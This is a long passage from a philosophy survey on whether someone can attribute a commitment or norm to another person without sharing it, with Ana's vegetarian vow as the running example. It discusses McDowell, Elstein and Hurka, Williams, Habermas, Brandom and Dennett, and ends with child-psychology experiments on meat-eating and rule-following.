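But Blackburn doesn't count "cruel" or "courageous" among the shapeless concepts. People use such words partly to influence what others do, which works only if the listener knows roughly what sort of conduct the words describe. On his view, an outsider has a fair chance of following Ana's vow against cruelty but much less chance of following the comedian's promise.

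### Separating description from evaluation

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, concede more to McDowell than Hare did. They grant that nobody can determine what the important thick concepts apply to without making some evaluations, and that his argument works against the simplest analysis, on which a thick concept is a complete description with approval or disapproval added. That analysis might suit an insulting word for Germans, which applies to all Germans and condemns them for being German, but it doesn't suit "courageous" or "kindly". But they think description and evaluation can be separated in other ways.

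The description in a word's meaning may be incomplete. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good because of some property it has as a distribution, without specifying the property. Someone who calls a distribution "just" on the grounds that generous people brought it about is misusing the word, since that is the wrong sort of property. But the word's meaning leaves open whether people should get equal shares or shares in proportion to their merit. Allan Gibbard had already analysed "lewd" similarly. Someone who calls an act "lewd" implies that it goes beyond some limit on sexual display, without specifying where that limit is.

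Dancy objected to Gibbard that any descriptive meaning, however slight, could stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka can accept this, because the neutral concept left over from "just" would cover every distribution, good or bad, and so would cover more than "just" does.

A description may also contain an evaluation. Integrity involves sticking to one's goals despite temptation, but only if the goals are good enough. A man who kept collecting beer mats while the Nazis rose to power, though tempted to join the fight against them, would not be showing integrity. Similarly, courage often involves accepting harm for the sake of something that matters more than the harm. If an employee sacrifices her career to make a purely symbolic protest against something her company has done, people who think symbolic acts have value in themselves may therefore call her brave, while people who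 care only about results will call her foolhardy.

Elstein and Hurka distinguish between what a community applies a word to and what the word really applies to. To find out what a community calls just, an outsider has to know which distributions its members think are good, and he can learn this as he learns other facts about them. He would have to know which distributions are in fact good to find out what is really just.

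Their example of nepotism shows that an outsider needs little opinion of his own to predict other people's moral verdicts. Suppose a mother cares 20 times as much about her own child's happiness as about a stranger's. One neighbour thinks parents may care up to 10 times as much, and another puts the limit at 30. The first neighbour will call the mother nepotistic and the second won't. An outsider who knows both limits can predict both verdicts, even if he has never thought about what the limit should be.

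### Four cases of cruelty

"Cruel" is a good test of these views because the most obvious description of it fails. Hilary Putnam argued that the word can't simply mean "causes deep suffering" with disapproval added. Surgeons caused great pain before anaesthetics existed, but they weren't normally cruel. And a man who debauches a gifted young person, so that she never fulfils her talent, may be extremely cruel even if she never feels any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty involves causing something bad out of desire for it or indifference to it.

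| Case | Does it cause great pain? | Does it cause something bad, from desire or indifference? | Is it cruel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy sets fire to a cat's tail to hear the cat scream. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A surgeon in 1830 amputates a crushed leg to save the patient. | Yes | No, because he neither wants the pain nor is indifferent to it | No |
| A man debauches a gifted young pianist to ruin her career, and she enjoys it. | No | Yes, if wasting a talent is bad | Yes |
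| A farmer kills a contented cow painlessly and sells the beef. | No | Ana thinks so, but Ben doesn't | Disputed |

An outsider who looked only for pain would be right about the cat but wrong about the surgeon and the pianist. With Elstein and Hurka's description, he would be right about all three, provided he knew that people there think wasting a talent is bad.

Ana and Ben disagree about the farmer because they disagree about how bad death is for a cow. Ana thinks an early death is a serious loss to a cow, and that someone who kills one for money can't care about that loss very much. Ben thinks a cow that never sees death coming loses nothing important. Each can predict what the other will say, so their disagreement doesn't prevent Ben from following Ana's use of "cruel".

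Suppose the farmer is fond of the cow and weeps all the way to the slaughterhouse. Even people who agree with Ana about death might disagree about whether the farmer is indifferent to it. Ben can't settle the question from what he already knows about her views. He has to consider what upsets her about the killing, or ask her.

A defender of McDowell could say that the analysis only moves the difficulty from "cruel" to "bad", because the things Ana's community thinks bad may be as miscellaneous as the things it calls cruel. Elstein and Hurka accept that if there are no general principles about what is bad, there won't be any about what is cruel either, but they hold that "cruel" may still be analysable in terms of "bad". Their analysis helps an outsider who is willing to find out what people value, but it doesn't help Theo, who isn't willing.

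The farm also complicates Ben's record of Ana's commitments. With the sweets, he combined her norm with his own belief about gelatine. If he combined her vow against cruelty with his own view of cruelty, he would record that she may eat this farmer's beef. Ana would reasonably object. She would want to know about the gelatine, but Ben has no new facts about the cow to tell her. He only attaches less importance to its death. To record what she took on, he should generally rely on his own beliefs about the facts and on her values. This division isn't exact, because she vowed to avoid cruelty, not whatever she happened to think cruel, and an argument might one day convince her that she had been wrong about cows.

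### Understanding a value without living by it

Williams agreed with McDowell that an outsider can't rely on a neutral description of what a thick concept covers. But he thought an insightful observer who doesn't share a community's values could still learn to anticipate how its members use the concept, as long as she grasps its evaluative point in imagination.

Williams thought people who have lost a concept that their society once had are also in this position. One of his examples was chastity, which he thought modern societies had given up or drifted away from. Moore (2003) explains in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* that people who no longer hold an evaluative outlook can still understand it, as a historian can. If Ana's grandmother calls a neighbour unchaste, Ben can probably follow her. He knows what she disapproves of and what she thinks is at stake, even if he would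 never use the word himself.

Blomberg finds Williams's position obscure. If the observer isn't simply using a neutral description, it isn't clear how grasping the point of a value in imagination differs from accepting the value, or what she is relying on if she doesn't accept it.

A. W. Moore distinguishes a disengaged grasp of a concept, which lets someone recognise when it applies and understand the people who use it, from an engaged grasp, which also involves living by it. His example is the Sabbath. A woman who isn't Jewish may be able to tell an Orthodox friend that switching on a lamp would break the Sabbath, and may see why a day of rest matters so much to him, while using the lamps in her own house as usual. She and her friend might agree about every case, but they would plan their Saturdays differently, and only he would feel bad about switching on a light.

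This explains how the two states differ, but not how the woman follows her friend's concept. Perhaps she draws on values of her own. She may keep Sunday lunch free for her family and resent it when her employer rings. Ben can do the same when he thinks about Ana and the cow, since he was horrified by the boy and the cat. Someone who had never minded what happened to an animal would have much less to draw on. Moore can therefore agree with McDowell that following a thick concept takes more than detached observation, while denying that it takes commitment.

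Moore (2003) also defends a stronger claim of Williams's, that outsiders can recognise judgements as knowledge even when they can't make those judgements themselves. For example, we can recognise that people in 1960 knew that no one had ever walked on the moon, even though it would be false to say "No one has ever walked on the moon" today. In the same way, Ben might recognise that the grandmother knew her neighbour was unchaste, though he would not use the concept himself.

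This seems to conflict with Brandom's analysis of "knows", on which Ben must himself be committed to whatever he says someone else knows. The moon example doesn't quite remove the conflict. People today can at least say that no one had walked on the moon by 1960, even if, as Moore suggests, this isn't exactly what people knew then. Williams denied that thick concepts have purely factual counterparts, so Ben has no similar replacement for "unchaste". If he says that the grandmother was right, he seems to accept some criticism of the neighbour. He would probably do better to say that the grandmother knew what the neighbour had done and what her own community's rules said about it. Moore calls his own defence of Williams partial, and is much more sceptical about Williams's further claim that people can't recover a concept once reflection has led them to abandon it.

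### Winch on rules and actions

Someone might correctly predict what people will call cruel or unchaste without understanding why they act as they do. Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that an observer can understand social action only through the participants' own rules.

Winch's reason was that an observer can't say what people are doing until she knows what counts as doing the same thing. A meteorologist can sort clouds by any system that suits her, but people already have their own system for sorting what they do. Winch discusses the parable in which a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men, while a tax collector asks for mercy. An observer who recorded only that two men stood in the temple and spoke couldn't tell whether both were praying, because she would also need to know what prayer is in their religion.

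An observer can still use ideas that the people she studies don't have. Winch's example is "liquidity preference", an economist's term for the wish to hold money rather than other assets. Business people may never use the term, but an economist can explain it only with ideas they do use, such as money and profit.

Winch developed his view in a 1964 essay about the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by asking a question, giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard didn't believe in witches, but while living among the Azande he ran his own household by the oracle and reported that this worked as well as any other method he knew. Winch objected when Evans-Pritchard judged Zande beliefs by the standards of science, but he didn't suggest that an observer had to believe in the oracle to understand the people who used it.

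Winch asks an outsider to learn the rules, including what would count as breaking them. Evans-Pritchard went further and followed the rules himself without holding the beliefs behind them. Neither suggests that Ben must give up beef to understand what Ana is doing when she refuses the stew.

### Habermas on grasping reasons

Jürgen Habermas asked for more in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, a two-volume work of 1981 that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, opened the mature period of his thought. In the first volume, he argues that an interpreter can't grasp people's reasons as reasons without judging whether they are good. The argument goes roughly like this:

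1. To understand what somebody says, an interpreter must know what reasons she would give for it if someone challenged her.
2. A reason is meant to support something, so he must see how it is meant to support what she said.
3. He can't see this without considering whether it does support it.
4. He therefore has to take a position, by accepting the reason, rejecting it, or leaving the matter open.

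The argument applies to reasons but not to other causes. If Ana refuses the stew because she feels sick, Ben can understand why without asking whether her nausea is justified. But suppose she says, "Cows are terrified in slaughterhouses." Ben would miss her reason if he had no idea why this might count against eating beef. Once he sees that people who buy beef pay for whatever happens in slaughterhouses, he will find it hard not to wonder whether she is right. He may decide that a well-run slaughterhouse doesn't frighten cows.

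Habermas concludes that an interpreter can't remain a mere observer. *Habermas on understanding* describes the interpreter as a "virtual participant" who joins the people he studies in a debate about whether their practice is rational. The aim is truth that holds beyond any one culture, and according to the article, the success of Habermas's theory depends on this model. The participation is only virtual because the interpreter wants to understand what people are doing and doesn't share their practical aims.

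This doesn't require Ben to agree with Ana. If he decides her argument about slaughterhouses is bad, he has judged it as thoroughly as if he had accepted it. Habermas also allows an interpreter to abstain when he isn't in a position to decide. So even the strongest version of the thesis doesn't imply that attributing a commitment requires sharing the values behind it.

Thomas McCarthy, who translated the book into English, and the German philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach objected to the claim that understanding a reason requires judging it. A historian, for example, may read that a doctor bled his patients because he believed that too much blood caused their fevers. She can see why this was a reason for him without asking whether it was a good one, and if she is writing about doctors' fees, the question may never occur to her. She can report the argument from the doctor's point of view, much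 as Raz's detached speaker reports what vegetarianism requires.

The historian might go through four hundred such cases in a month without once considering the question, so it doesn't help much to say that she has abstained, as a juror does when he hears the evidence and can't make up his mind. If never considering the question counts as leaving it open, then anyone who has never thought about a question has taken a position on it, and Habermas's claim becomes much less interesting.

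The best reply on Habermas's behalf is that the historian is judging the doctor's reasoning without noticing it. Suppose her notes said that he bled his patients because he thought they had too little blood. She would check the manuscript again, because bleeding would make the shortage worse. She uses her own judgment of whether a belief supports a treatment to decide whether she has read the doctor correctly, even if she never says whether his treatment was any good.

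This is a good reply, but it defends a weaker thesis than Habermas's original one. The historian has to judge whether the doctor's belief, if true, would support bleeding, but not whether it was true or whether he should have bled anybody. She is much like Davidson's interpreter, who needs to share many standards of reasoning with a speaker but can reject any particular belief.

A defender of Habermas might say that this separation fails when the reasons are moral. To see how "Cows are terrified" supports "I won't eat beef", Ben has to see terror as a reason not to cause it, and that is already a value. He probably shares that value with Ana, and they disagree mainly about the facts or about how much a cow's terror matters. If he didn't share it, he would have to imagine terror being a reason for Ana, as the woman with the lamps imagines the Sabbath being a reason for her friend.

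If Ben couldn't imagine even that, he wouldn't understand Ana's reason, but he could still attribute a commitment to her. The dinner guest who refuses any plate with an odd number of peas may never explain himself. Ben can still know that the guest has bound himself to this rule, and can tell when he has broken it, without seeing anything in its favour. Habermas's argument is about understanding why people hold themselves to something, which isn't necessary for knowing that they do.

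### Imagining, assessing and holding

"Ben shares Ana's values" could mean that he can imagine her outlook, that he is disposed to judge things by it, or that he holds it himself.

An outsider who can imagine Ana's view of animals can work out what she would find cruel and why it would upset her, though he may have to stop and think. If he is disposed to assess things by her view, he does this without trying. After years of dinners with her, he may catch himself checking packets for gelatine or wincing when the host adds fish sauce to the vegetables. If he holds the view himself, he thinks that she is right about animals and that this gives him a reason to change what he eats.

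Someone can be disposed to assess things by an outlook they don't hold, or hold an outlook without being disposed to assess things by it. A lapsed Catholic may still feel guilty about eating meat on Good Friday, long after deciding that the Church has no authority over what he eats. A new vegetarian may be wholly convinced and keep forgetting to ask whether a soup is made with meat stock.

Ben can apply Ana's actual norm without even imagining her outlook, because he can learn which foods come from slaughtered animals and check. If she had instead vowed to avoid cruelty, a list of her earlier verdicts would cover only cases very like those on it, and for the rest he would need to imagine what matters to her. He would be quicker and probably more reliable if he were disposed to assess things as she does, but the swindler and the woman with the lamps can both judge new cases without holding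 the relevant values. If Ben couldn't imagine what Ana would think of the weeping farmer, he could still say that she had vowed to avoid cruelty, but he would have to ask her whether she may eat the beef.

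## Whether the attributor must belong to some normative practice

Ben has never taken Ana's vow, but he has made other promises, and friends have told him off for breaking some of them. The outsiders in the earlier examples are all like him in this. Even Theo, who took no interest in why people minded cruelty, presumably thought his university owed him his salary. Suppose instead that an alien watches the dinner, and that where it comes from nobody holds anybody to anything. It can predict every movement at the table, including Ana reaching past the stew for the lentils. Can it attribute a commitment to her?

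If "Ana is committed to not eating meat" is a plain description, like "Ana is asleep", the visitor can presumably learn to make it by watching, but if it is a normative judgement, the visitor may lack something needed to make it.

### Whether reports of belief contain an "ought"

Allan Gibbard holds that claims about what people mean are claims about what they ought to accept, and he says much the same about reports of what they think. In a 2003 passage that Kazemi quotes, he says that when he attributes a thought to someone, "I'm somehow speaking oughts". For instance, if Ana means beef by "beef" and accepts "This contains beef", she ought to accept "This contains meat". If Ben said that Ana meant beef but saw no reason why she should accept the second sentence, it would be hard to know what he meant.

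This may seem to make endorsement necessary again, because Gibbard also thinks that "ought" judgements are a kind of plan. On his view, roughly, Ben judges that Ana ought to do something by planning to do it himself if he were ever in exactly her position. So when Ben says what Ana means, he is planning which sentences to accept if he were in her position.

But these plans concern how to reason with her words. Ben plans not to accept both "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is not wrong", but this doesn't commit him to accepting the first. He has endorsed a standard of reasoning, but he already had to do that to fill in his record of her commitments. If the meaning of "wrong" alone settled which acts are wrong, he would have to endorse more. Even then, he could say that Ana accepts a sentence she ought to reject, as he would say of any other mistake of hers.

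In *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore deny that attributing beliefs is normative in itself. They argue against a view that Dennett thought many philosophers were coming to share. On this view, beliefs don't strictly speaking exist, but people can't in practice do without talking about them, and all such talk involves some interpretation. Fodor and LePore observe that this account of belief talk doesn't explain why people should need it if there are no beliefs for it to refer to.

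Someone who thinks beliefs do exist can give a simpler account. Ana's belief that the stew contains beef is a state that causes her to leave the stew alone, whether or not anyone is interpreting her. Saying she has this belief needn't involve an "ought" any more than saying she has a fever does. This account is reasonable for beliefs but doesn't carry over easily to promises. Ana's promise to her sister still binds her when she has forgotten it, and no examination of her brain would show whether her sister had since released her from it.

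### A test for normative judgements

Nick Zangwill and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argue more systematically that reports of belief aren't normative, and Kazemi sets out and disputes their argument. It relies on two features of normative judgements that anyone who understands such judgements supposedly recognises without investigating the world.

Zangwill calls the first feature the Because Constraint. Anyone who makes a normative judgement must be ready to say what non-normative fact makes it true. If a guest calls the wine terrible and can only say that it just is, the others will wonder whether he understands the word. A speaker may give another normative judgement as his reason, but the explanation must eventually reach a non-normative fact. For example, I ought to open the window because I ought to let in some air, and I ought to let in some air because I can hardly breathe.

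The second feature is supervenience, which means that two things alike in every non-normative respect must also be alike in every normative respect. For example, nobody can coherently say that one car is good and another, exactly like it in every other way, is not.

Reports of belief don't seem to have either feature. Ben needs evidence to say that Ana believes the stew contains beef, but he doesn't have to name a non-normative fact that makes his report true. Footprints in the sand are evidence that somebody walked there, but they don't make it true that somebody did. Nor does anyone have to accept that people who are physically alike must have the same beliefs. Most philosophers of mind think that beliefs depend on the brain, but millions of people think that a mind can survive the death of its body, and they aren't confused about the word "believe", though they may be wrong about the mind.

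Zangwill adds that what Ana believes explains why she ought to draw certain conclusions, not the other way around.

Kazemi accepts all these observations about belief but replies that commitments behave the same way, although they are clearly normative. If he is right, a judgement can fail the test and still be normative. His reply depends on distinguishing commitments from obligations, since commitments explain obligations just as beliefs explain what a person ought to conclude.

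| Judgement | A natural reason to give | Must the explanation go on to something non-normative? |
|---|---|---|
| "This car is good." | It is fast and cheap. | It already has. |
| "Ana believes the stew contains meat." | She believes it contains beef. | No |
| "Ana is committed to the stew's containing meat." | She is committed to its containing beef. | No |
| "Tom ought to come to the cinema." | He promised to. | No, according to Kazemi |

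The last row matters most for Kazemi's argument, since nobody doubts that "ought" is normative. Suppose Tom stays at home. Someone can explain that this was wrong because he broke his promise, and Kazemi thinks the explanation can stop there. Tom's spending the evening on his sofa shows that he broke the promise, but not why breaking it was wrong.

An obvious objection is that Tom is bound because he made certain noises, which is a non-normative fact. Kazemi answers with the example of signing a contract, which is already a way of undertaking a commitment. If we describe the signing instead as leaving ink at the bottom of a page, we no longer seem to have explained why anybody is bound.

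His case about supervenience is weaker. He thinks it is coherent to suppose that someone has made a promise in one situation but not in another that is identical in every non-normative respect. But suppose that in both situations Ana says the same words to the same sister, with the same thoughts, in a country with the same customs. If Ben insisted that she had promised in only one of them, and that nothing else differed, he would sound about as odd as the man with the two cars.

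Even if supervenience holds for commitments, this would only make them more like other normative matters. So neither half of the test gives the visitor a reason to think that "Ana is committed" is a plain description.

### Brandom's objection to Dennett

The visitor doesn't need normative judgements because it only wants to predict what people will do. Dennett's intentional stance is a method for making such predictions, and Brandom argues in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* that such a method can't be the basis of an account of belief.

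1. To attribute a reason to someone is to attribute an "ought". If Ana wants to avoid meat and believes that the stew contains beef, it follows that she ought, other things being equal, to leave it.
2. It doesn't yet follow that she will leave it. A predictor also needs Dennett's assumption of rationality.
3. According to Dennett's 1971 paper, whether a thing is an intentional system depends on the strategy that somebody uses to explain what it does and predict what it will do next.
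4. But someone who has a strategy already has beliefs and aims. If those also depend on an interpreter, that interpreter's beliefs and aims need explaining too, and so on without end.

The first two steps distinguish predicting what Ana will do from attributing a reason to her. The last two concern how the visitor can have any beliefs about Ana.

John Searle has pressed this regress against views like Dennett's. He distinguishes things that have meaning in their own right from things that have it only because of somebody else. Marks on a shopping list mean eggs because people use them that way, so their intentionality (the property of being about something) is derived. If all intentionality were derived, there would be nobody to derive it from. Searle concludes that some of it must be original, and that human minds have the original kind because of what brains can do.

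Brandom agrees that the regress has to stop, but he stops it at a community. Its members treat one another as committed and entitled through their actions, before any of them has words for it. He imagines people who may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree, and who beat anyone who enters without one. They might also bar the offender from the weekly festival, in which case breaking one rule changes what he may do under another. These people's actions have meaning without an outsider's interpretation because they interpret one another. Each member's intentionality depends on how the others treat him, but the community as a whole has original intentionality.

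The answer is ingenious but quick, and other philosophers have found this part of the book hard to accept. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the first chapter one of the book's most unsatisfactory sections. The regress could start again because the answer relies on the word "treat". If a person can treat someone as committed only by having a thought about commitments, Brandom has assumed what he set out to explain. He therefore needs a kind of treating that comes before thought, such as the beating at the hut.

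### Dennett's reply

Dennett replied in *The Evolution of "Why?"* (2010), an essay on Brandom's book. His main objection was that Brandom starts with communities whose members already hold one another to norms, when the existence of such communities itself needs explaining. Dennett looks for the explanation in natural selection.

Dennett had already rejected the idea that people have a special, original kind of intentionality. In a 1987 paper he described a drinks machine built to accept American quarters, which someone moves to Panama, where the quarter-balboa sets off the same mechanism. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States but the machine's function in Panama, although nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thinks people are in the same position, except that natural selection takes the place of the machine's owner. If so, the regress ends in a process that has no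 beliefs.

Rouse's *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* discusses a version of this account that Dennett published in 2014. Before life there were cycles, such as the tides and thousands of chemical reactions. Membranes formed around some of the chemical cycles and kept chance collisions from disrupting them, so those cycles lasted longer and made more copies of themselves. In Dennett's view, from then on there were reasons why their parts were arranged as they were, long before anybody could state a reason.

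Rouse agrees that living things can succeed or fail, but doubts that this gives them reasons with any definite content. When a prairie dog dives into its hole because a kite's shadow passes over it, the philosopher Robert Cummins says it has mistaken the kite for a predator. John Haugeland replied that one could just as fairly say it had made no mistake about predators and that prairie dogs are skittish. The animal's survival doesn't depend on which description is right. Bees that navigate by the sun will also accept a green triangle many times the sun's apparent size. If a bee has a reason to fly in a certain direction, it isn't clear whether the reason concerns the sun or any bright patch in roughly the right place.

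Ana's vow is different because when she orders tuna, her friends can ask whether she meant the vow to cover fish, and she has to answer. Rouse thinks that language opened up reasons of this more definite kind, and that Brandom and his colleagues are therefore right to draw a sharper line than Dennett does between human thought and animal cognition. He agrees with Dennett that the line has an evolutionary explanation.

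Dennett's reply leaves most of Brandom's account of commitment intact, since we can't learn what a practice's members are doing from its history. But it weakens the regress argument. If natural selection can give a creature beliefs without a community, the visitor may have beliefs about Ana although it has never belonged to one. Brandom would need another reason to think the visitor can't attribute a commitment to her.

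### Whether punishment is enough

Another objection to Brandom's example of the beatings at the hut is that the ordinary idea of a sanction already presupposes a norm. Lauer cites Gideon Rosen's *Who Makes the Rules around Here?* (1997) and work by Sebastian Rödl for this objection. Hitting a man with a stick is punishment only if the hitter does it because he takes the man to have done something wrong. If so, Brandom can't explain norms by pointing to punishment.

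Brandom can answer with a less demanding idea of punishment from the psychology of learning, on which people punish an action whenever they respond in a way that makes it less likely to happen again. The visitor could observe this without knowing anything about right and wrong. Brandom officially treats this part of the account as optional, though Lauer stresses that Brandom thinks it is available.

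The thinner idea avoids the circularity but provides very little. Lauer illustrates this with Haugeland's thought experiment about a group of early hominids without language or thought. They tend to copy one another, encourage copying and discourage anything unusual. Over time they settle into shared ways of behaving, which their reactions sustain. Lauer points out that even if we call these norms, nothing so far distinguishes the hominids from hens maintaining a pecking order. In particular, the hominids can't all be wrong, because whatever they all go along with is thereby correct.

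The guests at dinner, by contrast, could all be wrong about the sweets. Brandom tries to account for this with his separate records. Everyone who keeps score distinguishes what Ana takes herself to be committed to from what she is really committed to, and so treats her commitments as going beyond what anyone thinks they are.

Lauer reports that several commentators find this insufficient. The visitor can see that Ana thinks she may eat the sweets, that Ben thinks she may not, and that Carla, who believes they are set with pectin, agrees with Ana. It can also see that each of them distinguishes what Ana thinks from what is so. But all it can observe is the three people's opinions, and nothing that makes one of them correct. The commentators conclude that Brandom has explained why commitments look objective to the people who have them, but hasn't shown that they are objective.

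### When the observer becomes a participant

Lauer thinks this objection asks an observer to see something only a participant can see. He finds the answer in the last chapter of *Making It Explicit*, where Brandom says that an interpreter has to use the norms of her own concepts to say what other people's norms require beyond the cases they can get right themselves.

Suppose Ben wants to say that Ana is bound not to eat the sweets even though everybody else at the table thinks she may. He can't derive this from the verdicts they have given. He has to apply the word "gelatine" to what is in the bowl himself, and accept that he may be applying it wrongly. He is then doing the same kind of thing as the people he is describing, which Lauer sums up as "going normative is going native".

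Lauer gives two reasons for not trusting the view from outside. First, if the commentators are right, there could be creatures who consistently took themselves and one another to be thinking, but who weren't. Lauer finds this unintelligible, since a creature that thinks it is thinking is already thinking. Second, a visitor from outer space who watched us the way we watch an imaginary community of scorekeepers could take everything we say for a very complicated game with no meaning. The visitor would be missing something that no further detail about our movements and noises would supply.

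He still sees value in outside observation, which he compares to standing on a diving platform in the middle of a swimming pool. From the platform, a person can see the pool's shape and patterns in how the swimmers move, which nobody can see from the water, but she can't swim there. People can take both positions, but not at the same time.

Another objection is that Brandom's account is circular. Peter Grönert, whom Lauer discusses, points out that an interpreter must already understand the difference between what she takes to be correct and what is correct, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Lauer replies that the account would be circular only if Brandom were trying to translate talk of meaning into other terms. On Lauer's reading, Brandom is trying to say what people have to do to count as talking, much as someone can say what counts as a proper serve without playing tennis.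 This is a fair defence of a more modest project, though Lauer admits that Brandom doesn't always describe his book that way.

"Going native" also suggests more than the argument supports. Ben uses his own concepts of gelatine, slaughter and promising, which he learned before he met Ana. An anthropologist who says that the Azande gave poison to a chicken uses her own concepts of poison and chickens. Both must belong to some practice in which people can use words correctly or incorrectly and can correct one another, but almost any human upbringing provides that. Neither has to join the group whose norms they are describing.

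Lauer allows that an observer could learn from the structure of the practice that its members treat one another as bound by norms that go beyond their own opinions. So the visitor could say that people at this table hold Ana to some norm, but not which norm it is or whether she may eat the sweets.

A sceptic may reply that the visitor could test the sweets for gelatine and match the result to Ana's vow. But if the visitor can classify something as gelatine, and can be mistaken about it, it already uses a concept. Brandom thinks only members of a community with norms can use concepts, so he would say that the example is misdescribed and the visitor already belongs to a normative practice. Dennett thinks a long enough history of natural selection would be sufficient without a community. Whether the visitor can work out what Ana is bound to do therefore depends on the much broader question of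 whether using concepts requires a community.

### Keeping score and answering for it

Brandom's attributor may still seem too much like an observer. Habermas complained that the attributor resembles an audience member assessing a speech, whereas in conversation a speaker expects her listener to answer yes or no. In his reply, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom calls this description fair on the whole. He associates attributing a commitment with the attitude of a scorekeeping observer, and acknowledging one with the attitude of a participant.

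Brandom denies that this is a defect. Habermas thinks that people use language to reach a shared understanding, but Brandom thinks that people use it for many purposes and that language as a whole has none. He also thinks that two people can do something together without seeing things the same way. He compares them to ballroom dancers, who share a dance by making different movements, one stepping forward while the other steps back. He even allows that there could be people, very unlike us, who make claims and draw inferences without ever expecting an answer.

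He does keep one feature that brings the scorekeeper into the game: others can challenge a claim. When Ben tells the host, "Ana must not eat that," he isn't asking Ana for anything, and she may be out of the room. But the host can ask Ben how he knows, and if he has confused Ana with her sister, he ought to take the claim back. Ben is therefore taking part in a conversation about Ana's vow, even though he only observes the vow itself. The visitor, as described, observes both the vow and the conversation without taking part in either.

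Habermas also worried that Brandom turns norms into facts that people merely discover, like the mass of the universe. Brandom replies that there are normative facts, but people make them. Before any creatures treated one another as committed, there were no commitments, and so no facts about them. Other kinds of facts already existed, including the fact that no one was using concepts yet.

On this view, "Ana is committed to not eating meat" can state a fact and still be normative, so describing her and judging her are less sharply distinct than they seemed.

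### Whether beliefs about norms are enough

Stephen Turner takes the visitor's side in *Explaining the Normative* (2010). He argues that beliefs about norms explain everything that needs explaining, so we have no reason to suppose that there are normative facts as well. Ana leaves the stew because she believes she is bound to leave it. Her friends reproach her over the bacon sandwich because they believe she is bound too, and because they grew up among people who reproached one another for such things. Adding that she really is bound explains nothing more about what she or her friends do.

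Turner's comparison is with taboo. An anthropologist can explain why people won't touch a certain canoe by saying that they believe it is taboo, without supposing that the canoe has any dangerous power. Turner calls such beliefs "good bad theories" because they are false but help people act together.

This is hard to fault as an account of explanation. The visitor predicted the whole evening without assuming that anyone was bound to do anything. A critic who thinks the account missed something has to say what, without just repeating that it missed the norms.

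But people don't attribute commitments only to explain behaviour. Suppose Ana's sister took the vow, but Ana misremembers it as her own and all her friends believe her. Everyone at the table then has the same beliefs as if Ana had taken the vow, so her friends reproach her in the same way over the bacon sandwich. Yet if an old letter revealed the mistake, they would think they had been unfair to her. They treat whether she had bound herself as a separate question from who believed she had.

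Turner can reply that the letter only reveals who said what many years ago, and that people there believed saying such things binds them. He can explain the friends' embarrassment in the same way as their reproaches. But his explanation doesn't help a friend decide whether to apologise, because she has to judge whether the reproach was fair, and knowing that everyone believed it was doesn't help her do that.

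The visitor would have the same trouble if the host asked it for advice. It could say at once whether Ana will eat the sweets, and add that she will be upset if she ever sees the packet. But if the host asked whether it would be all right to offer her one, the visitor could only predict what the others would say. After enough dinners it might learn to say "She must not eat those" at the right moments, as Raz's detached speaker does. If it also gave reasons when the host challenged it, and withdrew the remark when Carla produced a packet that listed pectin, little would distinguish it from Ben.

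## What experiments show about people who attribute norms they do not hold

Ben is imaginary, so we should ask whether real people can do what he does. A single clear case of someone correctly attributing a commitment they don't share would show that attribution doesn't require sharing. Psychologists have found that people's own values influence what they attribute to others. Even many such findings couldn't show that sharing is required, because an influence can be strong without being necessary. But they do matter for how far Ben should trust his judgement of Ana.

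### Meat-eating children judge a vegetarian

Hussar and Harris (2009), in *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, came close to staging Ben's dinner. They interviewed 55 American children aged six to ten. Seventeen had given up meat although their families ate it, 19 were vegetarians from vegetarian families, and 19 ate meat. The interviewer described three other children to each of them. Susan had promised not to eat meat because she thought of animals as her friends and didn't want to hurt them. Rachel had promised not to eat it because she disliked the taste. Lisa had never made such a promise. The children then said how bad it would be for Susan, Rachel, Lisa or themselves to eat a hamburger, a ham sandwich and three other kinds of meat. The scale ran from "OK" to "very, very bad", and the average answers came out roughly like this:

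| Who eats the meat | Children who eat meat | Vegetarians from meat-eating families | Vegetarians from vegetarian families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan, who promised for the animals' sake | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad |
| Rachel, who promised because of the taste | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Lisa, who never promised | OK | OK | OK |
| The child herself | OK | Very bad | Very bad |

The children who ate meat thought it would be very bad for Susan to eat a hamburger but fine for them to eat one. They held her to a commitment that they had not made and did not think applied to them.

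The children probably did share Susan's norm that people should keep their promises, but they judged Rachel less severely even though she had promised too. Hussar and Harris suggest that the children may have been thinking of the harm to animals when they judged Susan. If that harm were their only concern, they should have judged Lisa just as severely, since eating a hamburger harms the same animals whoever eats it. They seem to have applied Susan's reason when judging her, but not when judging Lisa or themselves.

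One weakness of the design is that each child judged all four people five times, which may have encouraged different answers for different people. Another is that the children said how bad the eating would be, not whether Susan was obliged to abstain, though it's hard to see why else eating a hamburger would be worse for her than for Lisa.

The vegetarian children did not apply their own norm to other people. In an earlier study of 48 children, reported in the same paper, all 16 vegetarians from meat-eating families explained their diet by the death or suffering of animals. Yet they thought it was about as acceptable for someone else to eat a roast beef sandwich as to read during recess. Vera, who thinks that nobody ought to eat meat, would disagree with them.

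### Three-year-olds and a puppet who joins the game

Much younger children can treat a rule as binding on some occasions and not others. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught 24 German three-year-olds a game called "daxing". A player used a red and blue block as a die, and could put another block through a hole in a styrofoam wall only if the die landed with blue on top. After the child had played for a while, a puppet called Max arrived and announced either that he was going to dax too or that he would rather build. In both cases, he then just built something with the blocks.

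The children protested far more when Max had said that he was joining in. Some used normative words, as in "It does not go like this!", while others just told him what to do. With other factors set aside, whether Max had joined explained about half of the variation in normative protests (partial eta squared of 0.49) and 70 per cent of the variation in both kinds combined (0.70). Another 24 children, aged two, learned a simpler version and also protested more when Max had joined, but hardly ever in normative words.

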